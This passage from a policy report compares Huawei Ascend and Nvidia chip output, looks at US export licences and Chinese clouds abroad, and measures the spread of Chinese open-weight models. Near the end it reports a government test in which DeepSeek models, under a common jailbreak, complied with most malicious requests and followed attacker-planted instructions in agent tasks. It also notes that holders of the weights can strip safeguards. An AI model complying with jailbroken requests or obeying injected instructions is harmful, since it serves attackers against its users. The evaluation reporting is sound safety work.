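McGuire based Nvidia's 2025 figure on a statement by its chief executive and assumed growth of 50 per cent a year after that. McGuire also assumed that each new Nvidia chip makes up 20 per cent of production in its first year and 80 per cent in its second, and that Huawei makes only 910Cs in 2025, equal numbers of 910Cs and 950s in 2026, and only 950s in 2027. The median case matches the top of the public estimates that McGuire used for 2025, and the high case is double that. In the median case, Huawei's share starts below 3 per cent and falls to 1 per cent.

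A rough check for 2025 gives a figure close to his. McGuire rates Nvidia's best chip as about five times as powerful as a 910C, and the older Hopper generation as about 1.25 times as powerful. If 80 per cent of Nvidia's 4.5 million chips were the newer Blackwells, its output was equivalent to 3.6 million × 5 + 0.9 million × 1.25, or about 19 million 910Cs. Huawei's 800,000 are 4.2 per cent of that. The true share would be slightly higher, because not every Blackwell is as powerful as the best one.

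Huawei's share falls even though its production grows fivefold. The 950 scores lower than the 910C on this measure, while Nvidia's chips improve quickly. McGuire adds that Huawei would remain below half of Nvidia's total even if the number of Huawei chips rose a hundredfold by 2027.

He described his high case of 800,000 chips for 2025 as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier, and Epoch AI also settled on 800,000. His high case for that year therefore roughly matched the highest published estimates. His conclusion still holds, because it rests on the high case anyway, and Epoch AI's more detailed model gives nearly the same share for 2026. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both take chip specifications from Huawei's published plans, and Epoch AI's forecasts of Chinese memory start from SemiAnalysis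 figures.

McGuire left out other chipmakers, which he thinks favours China. He estimates that Google's chips would have added 34 per cent to Nvidia's computing power in 2025, while chips from Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, would have added 12 per cent to Huawei's.

### Where the measure misleads

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from memory, often limits how fast a model can write an answer, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory. Epoch AI projects that if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its 2028 output will be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's by bandwidth, compared with 1 per cent by calculating speed.

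The history of Nvidia's own chips helps explain the difference. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the chips' calculating speed with 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, but their memory bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A company three and a half years behind would therefore trail by a factor of about 5.5 in calculating speed (2^(3.5/1.43)) and about 2 in bandwidth. The 950DT trails Nvidia's B300 by roughly these factors.

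The 950DT's lower price narrows the gap further, though perhaps by less than it used to. Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, which would make their bandwidth per dollar equal. But Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. If $20,000 was the old price, the 950DT now costs $32,000 and the B300 offers 60 per cent more bandwidth per dollar.

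Huawei's software, however, limits how well its chips perform in practice. DeepSeek found that the 910C does about 60 per cent of an H100's work, although its specifications imply 80 per cent. Huawei's programming software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, which developers have refined over many years. Good software can matter as much as a new generation of chips. Epoch AI cites a test in which a different program for running models raised the output of the same Nvidia system nearly fivefold.

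McGuire asks whether China can match the United States in total computing power, and Chinese chip output as a share of Nvidia's is a good measure of that. The measure is less useful to a government that wants 2,000 chips and needs to know only whether Huawei will deliver them.

### Ascend and Nvidia chips compared

Chips calculate faster when each number is stored in fewer bits, so a fair comparison has to use the same number of bits for each chip. The table gives peak speeds from the two companies' specifications, in petaflops (quadrillions of calculations per second).

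| Chip | Available | Peak speed (petaflops) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 0.8 (16-bit) | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | 4 |
| Ascend 960 | late 2027 | about 4 (4-bit, planned) | above the H200 (planned) |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1 (16-bit), 2 (8-bit) | similar to the 950DT |
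| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 (4-bit) | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 35 (4-bit) | 22 |

The 910B, the older chip that Huawei pitched to Gulf and Thai customers in 2025, has one die instead of the 910C's two, so it has about half the computing power.

Published ratings of the 950PR disagree, probably because they are based on different number lengths. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places it between the H100 and the H200, while Epoch AI rates it at half an H100. Epoch AI's rating is right for 8-bit numbers. But the 950PR handles 4-bit numbers directly and the H100 does not, so a customer whose model works well in four bits could get about as many calculations from either chip.

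McGuire and Epoch AI both expect Nvidia's Rubin to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, at 35 petaflops to 2. The Ascend 960 should cut that ratio to about 9 late that year if Huawei keeps to its plan of doubling speed with each generation. Epoch AI expects a ratio between 9 and 18 in 2028, depending on how powerful Nvidia makes the next version of Rubin. The gap measured in time hardly changes. The first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024 should be the 970, in late 2028.

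### Training and inference

Ascend chips have done worse in training than in inference. During training, thousands of chips exchange results constantly for weeks, and a single slow link can hold up all the rest. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, attributed the difficulty of large Chinese training runs partly to defective chips and partly to supply being split among many developers.

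Huawei has had more success with its own models. In its 2025 paper on Pangu Ultra, the company reported training the 135-billion-parameter language model on 8,192 Ascend chips. Large runs are therefore possible, at least for engineers with inside knowledge of the hardware. DeepSeek's failure is more relevant to a foreign buyer, who would have neither that knowledge nor the skill of DeepSeek's engineers, who are among the best in China. As of September 2026, the leading Chinese developers still trained mostly on Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times. The House Select Committee on China (2025) alleged that DeepSeek depended on smuggled Nvidia chips.

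Huawei's Ascend chips are better suited to inference than to training, because each request needs fewer chips and the work is easier to divide. The chip first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but little memory traffic. It then generates the answer piece by piece, which takes a lot of memory traffic. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts. The 950DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth, so it is better at generating answers.

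DeepSeek now plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of the 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, The Straits Times reports. A year earlier, Patel and colleagues had found that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western hardware. The order is good evidence that the chip is usable for inference, though DeepSeek, unlike a partner state, could not have bought Nvidia's best chips instead.

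In the bargaining example, a Chinese system was worth 40 per cent as much as an American one for a training cluster and 90 per cent as much for a small inference project. These numbers were invented, but the evidence supports the view that Chinese systems compare better for inference than for training. The 40 per cent figure may even be too high.

### How large clusters make up for weak chips

Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. Nvidia links 72 GPUs in one rack so that every chip can communicate with every other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does the same with 384 910C chips, spread over 16 racks and joined by optical cables. By McGuire's five-to-one ratio, 72 of Nvidia's best chips equal 360 910Cs, so the two systems have about the same computing power.

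The CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware, so each calculation takes nearly four times the energy. The gap is smaller in 16-bit work, where Nvidia's lead per chip is also smaller. China has plenty of power for data centres, and a Gulf state might also accept the higher electricity bill. In a country with power shortages, paying for extra generating capacity could use up much of what the buyer saved on chips.

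The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, joins 8,192 chips. Huawei can't give that many chips full-speed links to one another, so it arranges them in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the system. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but messages between distant ones pass through shared links that can get congested. This layout suits some models well, such as "mixture-of-experts" models, which consist of many small networks and use only a few of them for each word. The operator can spread these networks over many chips that exchange very short messages.

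The Straits Times reports that Morgan Stanley's analysts see this kind of engineering narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI agrees that systems are Huawei's strongest area, but notes that the company doesn't publish the figures needed to judge how its network performs under load. Clusters also don't ease the shortage, since they use more chips for the same work. McGuire calculated that even in his high case, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks.

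### Chinese demand and the American licences

China's own companies want more chips than Huawei can make. Demand exceeded a million processors in 2025, according to the Bangkok Post. The 60 per cent price rise suggests that the shortage was still severe in 2026. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips equal half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Feith told the Senate that Chinese AI companies routinely admit to shortages.

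American chips could relieve some of this pressure. On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish licence data that the government normally keeps secret, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that suppliers had asked to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department approved 879,868. The approved chips included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

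An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the approvals come to roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is also Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output in 2026. If all the approved chips had been delivered, the year's supply from the two sources would have been roughly double Huawei's output alone.

McGuire warned that with enough American chips at home, China could spare Ascend chips for export and offer subsidised data centres to developing countries. If he is right, US chip sales to China weaken the American position in talks with third countries.

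So far this has had little chance to happen. No H200s had arrived by May 2026, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them.

Full delivery might not have freed many Ascends either. Chinese developers prefer Nvidia chips for training and use Ascends mainly for inference, so an imported H200 would often replace another Nvidia chip. The unapproved requests, for about 2.5 million chips, also exceed Huawei's annual output. They probably overstate real demand, since Nvidia and AMD both sought licences for some of the same customers, but even half that number would leave Huawei with buyers at home. The November 2026 rule limits chip sales to foreign data centres that serve many Chinese firms, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip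 License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Firms that lose rented Nvidia capacity abroad may also turn to Ascends.

### The Egyptian offer in Nvidia terms

Huawei's reported offer to Egypt of 2,008 Ascend chips can be set beside a Gulf approval, the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Suppose the Egyptian chips are 950DTs and each GB300 counts as one B300. In 4-bit work a 950DT does 2 petaflops and a B300 does 13.5:

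2,008 × 2 ÷ 13.5 ≈ 297 B300s

That is about 0.8 per cent of the 35,000 chips approved. In the older unit, the offer equals about 1,000 H100s. If the chips were 910Cs, they would be equal to about 400 of Nvidia's best chips at McGuire's ratio of five to one, or 1.1 per cent of the approval.

The 2,008 chips compare better on memory bandwidth. Each has 4 terabytes per second, against 8 for a B300, so together they match about 1,000 B300s, or 2.9 per cent of the Gulf figure. This comparison may be closer to the performance a government would notice when running existing models, before any loss from weaker software.

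Nvidia's GB300 combines two GPUs with a central processor. If the Commerce Department meant 35,000 of these units rather than 35,000 single GPUs, the Gulf approval was twice as large and all the percentages halve. McGuire seems to have read it this way, because he wrote that 35,000 GB300s equal half of Huawei's 2025 output in his high case, which is 800,000 910Cs. With one GPU each, the GB300s would equal 175,000 910Cs, or 22 per cent of that output. With two, the share is 44 per cent.

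Huawei would find it hard to replace a Gulf deal. To match 35,000 B300s in 4-bit work, it would need about 236,000 Ascend 950s, more than DeepSeek's entire order. It could not realistically supply the full 5GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which Heim estimated at 2.5 million B200s. Each B200 is worth at least four 950s, so Huawei would have to supply some 10 million chips. At its 2026 rate of production that would take nearly seven years, even if it supplied none to China.

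### Why output does not settle who gets the chips

The Egyptian order, by contrast, would take 0.13 per cent of Huawei's estimated 2026 production, or about one in eighty of the chips in DeepSeek's order. Huawei could fill it even if the production estimates were wrong by any plausible amount. Whether it would depends on how much Huawei and the Chinese government value a foothold abroad, compared with a domestic customer who will pay 60 per cent more than before. The Straits Times describes Huawei as the leader of a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology, so the government may well accept the loss of some domestic sales.

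Huawei rationed exports in 2025, when its chips were scarce. According to Bangkok Post, it offered the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand only the older 910B, in the low thousands, and kept the 910C for Chinese firms. Foreign customers could instead have remote access to a CloudMatrix in China. None of these offers had led to a final deal by July.

American officials disagreed about how to respond to Huawei's small offers. Supporters of the Gulf deals wanted to approve US chips quickly, before Huawei could lock in customers and ship larger volumes later. Others thought Washington had time to insist on stronger security conditions, because Huawei had only a few thousand old chips to sell.

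## Observed use of Chinese clouds and open-weight models abroad

A government that cannot get enough Ascend chips can still rent computing power from a Chinese cloud company or download a Chinese model, and customers in many countries already do both. The evidence comes from company announcements, market surveys and software platforms. Most of it records ordinary commercial use unrelated to the terms of a compute deal. The evidence on Chinese firms that rent Nvidia chips abroad concerns a gap in US security conditions, but none of the evidence concerns safety obligations.

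### Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent abroad

Alibaba Cloud is the largest Chinese provider by revenue. In September 2026 it had 107 availability zones (sites separate enough that one failure does not stop the others) in 31 regions (LiveNews.co.nz, *Alibaba Cloud Expands Global Infrastructure and AI Portfolio*, 2026). Its biggest base in Southeast Asia is Malaysia, where it opened two data centres in Johor, across the water from Singapore, in June 2026 (Computer Weekly, *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region*). In November it added its sixth data centre in the country (ServerNews, *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии*, 2026).

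Huawei Cloud had 34 regions in 2025, mostly in Asia, the Middle East and South America, according to Fierce Network's *China's cloud and AI giants build a parallel tech universe*. Tencent says its cloud business runs 55 data centres in 21 markets.

American companies still have far more cloud regions in the Middle East and North Africa than Chinese companies do. Wilson Center's *Cloud Competition is Heating up in MENA and China Expands its Presence* counted 15 belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and two each belonging to Alibaba and Huawei. The Chinese presence has grown since that count. Tencent announced a Saudi region with two availability zones in February 2025 (Data Center Dynamics, *Tencent Cloud launches first Middle East cloud region in Saudi Arabia*, 2025), and Alibaba opened its second data centre in Dubai that October (Finviz, *Tencent Wants Bigger Slice Of Middle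 East Cloud Boom*). In September 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, agreed with the Saudi telecoms operator Mobily to set up a region in Mobily's existing data centres (Global Times, *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand*, 2026).

In Africa, Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt in 2024, and Alibaba entered South Africa and Mozambique through the South African IT company BCX, according to ITWeb Brainstorm. Individual contracts can be small; ABI Research put Huawei's cloud deal with United Bank for Africa at $3 million. It considered price the main attraction of Chinese providers in Africa and Southeast Asia.

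The announced investments are also small compared with a Gulf compute deal. Tencent plans to spend $150 million in Saudi Arabia and $500 million on a third data centre in Indonesia, according to EqualOcean's *Tencent Cloud Expands Global Footprint with New Data Centers* (2025). At Business Recorder's estimate of $1 billion for 35,000 Blackwell chips, the Saudi sum would buy about 5,000 of them if none of it went on buildings or power. Alibaba's plans are much bigger. According to The Business Times' *Alibaba to add data centres in Europe, Middle East amid AI push*, it wants 20GW of data centres worldwide by 2032, four times the capacity of the full Abu Dhabi campus. But that figure is a target and includes China, where Alibaba had about half of its regions in 2025.

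### Market share and customers

In 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 70.6 per cent of world revenue from infrastructure as a service (rented servers, storage and networks), Alibaba had 7.2 per cent and Huawei had 4.1 per cent, according to Gartner figures reported by Fierce Network. Alibaba's share rose to 7.7 per cent in 2025.

Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Maintains Leading Position by Revenue as Asia Pacific's Largest Cloud Provider* (2026) also claims that the company has 22.5 per cent of the Asia Pacific market, based on Gartner's figures. Gartner's region includes China, as a note in Alibaba Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) states, and Alibaba leads the market there. The company's country rankings are therefore better evidence of foreign demand. In 2025 it came second in Malaysia and Indonesia and third in Singapore, where its revenue more than doubled. Alibaba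 gave no market shares for these countries, so the rankings don't show how far it was behind the leaders.

Huawei's public cloud revenue outside China grew by more than 50 per cent in 2024, according to Fierce Network, but its total cloud revenue fell by 3.5 per cent in 2025, to 32.2 billion yuan, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Slows to 2.2%*.

Many customers of Chinese clouds abroad are themselves Chinese. A senior Tencent executive said in 2025 that the company already served many Chinese firms investing in Saudi Arabia (Arab News, *Tencent Cloud accelerates Saudi expansion with new data region, AI services*). One customer of Tencent's Saudi data region is Keeta, the foreign arm of the Chinese food delivery company Meituan. Alibaba's annual report describes its overseas market as international customers plus Chinese companies expanding abroad. An analyst told Global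 Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that Chinese providers were now competing for local customers too. Alibaba has some well-known local customers, such as the operator of Malaysia's TNG eWallet app.

These figures also cover far more than AI. A shop that hosts its website on Alibaba's servers adds to Alibaba's market share, even though it wouldn't need AI chips or be part of a compute deal.

### The chips inside

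Companies seldom disclose which chips they have installed in a particular foreign data centre, so this has to be inferred from indirect evidence. Because US export controls keep Huawei from buying advanced American accelerators, its cloud presumably relies on its own Ascend chips for AI work.

Alibaba designs accelerators through its subsidiary T-Head and has put more than 100,000 of them on its public cloud, according to CIW's *Alibaba's AI cloud hits US$5B run rate*. DigiTimes reports that Alibaba told investors outside customers use over 60 per cent of these chips' computing capacity, and that it gave finance and autonomous driving as examples. CIW adds that more than 30 carmakers and autonomous driving companies use the chips. These customers seem to be mainly Chinese, though neither source gives their locations. ServerNews reports that Alibaba now wants to raise the share of its own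 chips and depend less on foreign ones, which implies that it still uses many foreign chips.

Tencent probably does too, since a company with an adequate domestic supply would hardly need the 150,000 H200s that Washington cleared it to buy.

### Huawei's offer to rent out a system in China

In 2025 Huawei offered remote access to a CloudMatrix 384 in China, which let it court foreign customers without exporting its scarce 910C chips, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives. Customers send their data and programs to the Chinese data centre and get the results back.

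Huawei gives up very little under this arrangement because it keeps the chips and can rent them to a Chinese company as soon as the foreign customer leaves. The customer is nearly certain to get access, since nobody has to ship anything, and can try the system without building a data centre.

But the service is a poor substitute for a data center campus. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, one CloudMatrix equals about 300 Nvidia H100s. The customer owns none of the hardware, and either Huawei or the Chinese government could cut off access. Confidential records would have to leave the country, which many data protection laws restrict, and a ministry would probably refuse to send them anyway. These limits might not matter to a university that wants to test a model on public data.

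Renting Huawei's Ascend chips through a cloud may not remove the legal risk of using them. The Commerce Department removed the words "anywhere in the world" from its May 2025 guidance on the chips, but the revised text still warns of penalties for unapproved use of the 910B, 910C and 910D. A foreign customer of CloudMatrix would be using 910Cs, though Washington would find that use harder to detect than a shipment of chips.

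Huawei has since planned a broader service, the AI Cluster Service, which was due to go on sale overseas on 30 November 2026, according to Global Times. If Huawei runs the service on Ascend chips in its foreign data centres, it could keep a customer's data in or near the customer's country, but it would have to export those scarce chips.

### Chinese companies on Nvidia chips abroad

Chinese AI developers, in turn, depend on American computing power, which they rent in large amounts in Southeast Asia. A cloud company in Malaysia or Singapore buys servers with Nvidia chips from a manufacturer such as Dell, then leases them to a Chinese developer, who uses them remotely from China. Until the remote-access rule of November 2026, US export rules generally allowed such leases. Bankers had agreed to lend about $500 million for one planned project, in which Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore,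 would have supplied ByteDance with computing power, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story.

Nobody has measured the whole trade. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72 per cent from 2024, but that figure includes some sales to Taiwan and China. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the amount available to Chinese developers was hard to assess but clearly large.

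The best-known figure is for Malaysia, where people in the industry estimate that about half of the 1.4GW of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The estimate is hard to check because Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, and it covers ordinary servers as well as AI chips. If only a tenth of the capacity serving the Chinese market (70MW) supplied AI accelerators, it could still run about 35,000 B200s at Heim's ratio of 2kW per chip, as many chips as the US approved for a Gulf company in November 2025.

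Nvidia requires its cloud partners to collect some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. The cap, a private security condition, is loose because it lets a partner earn nearly half its income from Chinese customers.

These customers raise the cost to Malaysia of American security conditions (c in the bargaining formula). Data centres made up 43.9 per cent of all investment the country approved in the first half of 2026, and a condition that shut out Chinese tenants could leave many of the buildings half empty, regardless of what Huawei offered. A safety obligation would not necessarily have that effect. For example, a duty to report large training runs would let Chinese tenants stay, although some might leave to keep their runs secret from the US government.

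### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Within days Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of breaking US export rules. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him as writing that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia GB300s and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". Kratsios wrote "likely" and did not tie the Thai servers to one model, but people often repeat his claim as a flat statement that K3 was trained in Thailand, as Fedasiuk did in his interview.

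Other accounts support the claim about the chips better than the claim about their location. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* summarises a report by The Information that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. According to that report, no single supplier had enough Blackwells, so Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers, and its engineers tuned the connections between the data centres. Those data centres could have been in Thailand, China or both. According to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), in November Bloomberg described documents in which Moonshot rented 32 servers with B300 chips inside China, but Moonshot disputes them. With the usual eight chips per server, that would be only 256 chips.

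Moonshot was also in talks with at least one European data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia GPUs, mainly for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. If the GPUs were B300s, matching 8,000 of them in 4-bit work would take about 54,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s.

The accounts rest on anonymous sources, disputed documents and an official's post on X, so the details may change. But in all of them, one of China's strongest open-weight models was developed on American hardware. If Washington managed to cut off this supply, later Chinese models might improve more slowly, which would weaken one part of the Chinese alternative, but Washington could not take back the models that developers have already published.

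### How far a Chinese cloud is independent of US permission

A Chinese cloud abroad still depends on the United States if it runs on Nvidia chips. If Alibaba or ByteDance equips a Malaysian data centre with them, the US government can block further shipments. The installed chips would keep working, so the pressure would build slowly as they aged and demand grew.

A data centre with Ascend or T-Head chips does not need Nvidia shipments, but limited Chinese production still constrains its chip supply, and customers face some legal risk. The Commerce Department claims authority over Ascend chips because Huawei uses American technology to make them, and it could perhaps extend that reasoning to other Chinese chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix in China is the hardest option for Washington to reach, but also the least useful to a government that wants its own infrastructure.

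Chinese clouds provide a fairly independent alternative for ordinary computing and modest amounts of inference, but not yet for large-scale AI, because the providers want more Nvidia chips than they can get. A partner state that threatened to move its large training projects to a Chinese cloud might be relying on a provider that is applying for the same American chips.

### How widely people use Chinese open-weight models

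Open-weight models are in a much stronger position, because copying them takes no factory capacity. Researchers have measured their spread in several ways, each with a different weakness.

Downloads are the simplest measure of how much open models are used. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre and colleagues analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Models from Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of those from American developers at 15.8 per cent. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, because an automated test may fetch the same model hundreds of times, while a bank can download a model once and run it for all its staff.

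Developers make derivative models by training a published model further, for instance on legal texts or in another language, which takes more effort than downloading it. Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford University reported in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that 63 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. Many derivatives are made by hobbyists, and most probably have few users.

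Traffic is a closer measure of actual use. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many competing models, counts tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *State of AI* (2025), its study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that Chinese open models averaged about 13 per cent of weekly tokens over a year and reached nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. By September 2026 Chinese models handled nearly 61.2 trillion tokens in one week, according to Global Times, which gave no total for comparison. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily and watch prices closely. Its count excludes requests sent directly to OpenAI or Google and the use of models that companies run on their own machines.

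Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared forks (copies that developers make of a software project to work on it) of projects related to language models around major US policy events. Forks rose by 0.143 per project per week for Chinese-linked projects and by 0.012 for American ones. The increase was clearest around export controls on computing power. This fits the idea that buyers turn to open models when they fear losing access, but the study covers only China and the United States. China was the target of the controls, so its response is a poor guide to how a partner state would respond to conditions on chips it can buy.

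Jin and colleagues find that American and Chinese researchers refer to Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, but that these models hardly appear in US patents. They suggest that legal review and worries about disclosure keep the models out, and that patents therefore understate their commercial use. Governments that buy AI go through similar reviews, so their ministries may adopt Chinese models less readily than developers do, or say less about using them.

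### Public projects in partner states

Several projects with state backing have built on Chinese models. In the UAE, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 released K2 Think in 2025. They built it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras, according to the technical paper *K2-Think* (2025). G42 had removed Huawei's equipment to secure its place in an American partnership, but it still used a Chinese model.

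In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme used Alibaba's Qwen3 as the base for a version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Earlier versions had used Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, so changing the base model was evidently not very hard. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, had installed DeepSeek in its main data centre.

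In Malaysia, the conglomerate YTL worked with Alibaba to develop ILMU, a family of Malaysian language models, according to Computer Weekly. YTL is also an Nvidia cloud partner and uses American chips in its data centres. So far it has not been forced to choose between its Chinese and American partners.

### The lag behind closed models, and their safeguards

Chinese developers now produce most of the leading open-weight reasoning models (Grogan, 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*). Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models were four months behind the best closed models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks.

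A lag of a few months gives American model developers little room to impose burdens. Suppose, using invented values, that the newest closed American model is worth 10 a month to a ministry and an open Chinese model is worth 9, after all running costs. The Chinese model is certain to be available because its developer has already published it. If Washington attaches no penalty to using it, the heaviest burden the ministry will accept is 10 − 9 = 1. For the training cluster in the earlier example, the limit was 90 out of 100. A company that sells the most capable AI product might value the Chinese model at only 5 and would accept a heavier burden.

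The lag also varies by task, which an average doesn't show. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion autonomously. A buyer who needs a model for one demanding task may have to wait much longer than four months for an adequate substitute.

Three DeepSeek models did poorly when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, tested their safeguards (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, 2025). When testers used a common jailbreak, wording meant to get round a model's refusals, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American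 models to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted in their tasks.

The Commerce Department promotes American AI exports, so it has an interest in such results, and DeepSeek has since released newer models. The gap is still too wide to dismiss. Heavy safety obligations on American developers could therefore reduce safety if they led customers to replace a well-protected model with one that complies with nearly every harmful request.

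Good safeguards would provide only limited protection once a model's weights are public. Commey notes that the provider of a hosted model can monitor its use and cut off a customer, while anyone who holds the weights can alter the safeguards directly. Published safeguards may still deter casual misuse because removing them takes some effort.

### Replacing a model and replacing the hardware

Grogan argues that holding a model's weights gives a government control, because no vendor can then withdraw the model. He has the US government in mind, but a partner state could reason the same way. It would still need hardware to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, and Moonshot recommends hosting the model on at least 64 connected server chips. A country that switches from an American model to K3 stops paying the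 American developer but may order more Nvidia chips.

A customer can therefore avoid a safety obligation on American developers by switching to a non-American model. If a chip licence places the obligation on the data centre instead, the customer has to switch hardware to avoid it. The table compares these two kinds of obligation for the main ways of running a model.

| What the customer uses | Would a duty on US model developers apply? | Would a duty on data centres with licensed US chips apply? |
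|---|---|---|
| A closed American model in a licensed data centre | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese open-weight model in the same data centre | No | Yes |
| The same model on Ascend chips in the country | No | No |
| CloudMatrix 384 in China | No | No |
| A small open-weight model on an office computer | No | No |

Small models need no licensed chips, which limits what a duty on data centres can achieve. But the training runs that safety proposals mainly target need thousands of accelerators, and the Chinese alternative is weakest for these projects.

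Chinese models and Chinese hardware could become less separate. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Ascend chips, and Huawei's engineers worked on the low-level software, according to CIW. A ministry abroad could then adopt the model and chips together with less trouble making them work. Inference needs few enough chips for Huawei to supply. Sixty-four chips are about 3 per cent of its reported offer to Egypt. Yet customers for large AI servers with Chinese chips were waiting up to six months in mid-2026, according to Asianet Newsable, and Moonshot itself relied heavily on Nvidia's H20 to run K3.

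### Usage and a government's readiness to switch

Most users of Chinese clouds and open-weight models outside China are companies and individual developers, many of them Chinese firms abroad. None of the surveys included a question on whether a condition in a US licence had influenced their choice. The figures on Alibaba data centres and Qwen downloads therefore do not show that the countries concerned would turn to China if American terms became too heavy.

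Many buyers add a Chinese service without dropping an American one. Forrester's *Navigating The Geopolitical Cloud* describes how organisations in Southeast Asia combine local, American and Chinese providers, partly to protect themselves against changes in US policy. This gives a customer some bargaining power, because its staff already know the Chinese system and could move more work to it. How much they could move depends on the Chinese provider's spare capacity, which may be limited.

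Low use of Chinese services is also weak evidence of loyalty to the United States. A government may avoid them because American terms are acceptable for now, then reconsider if those terms get worse. Host governments also make their own decisions about Chinese technology, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) stresses the role of the Gulf states' own choices in its spread.

The UAE has kept access to both Chinese and American computing. Alibaba opened its second Dubai data centre five months after the American campus deal and plans to expand there again. In the same period, the UAE accepted security conditions even though Alibaba was already operating there, and gained licence-free access to the best American chips for G42. The published terms did not force it to remove Alibaba.

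## Government purchases in which Huawei competed

Since 2025 Huawei has tried to sell AI chips to buyers in at least five countries. These attempts come closest to a direct test of whether a government would choose Chinese hardware over American. The American demands in these cases were security conditions or general warnings about Chinese suppliers, not safety obligations.

### The Gulf states and Thailand in 2025

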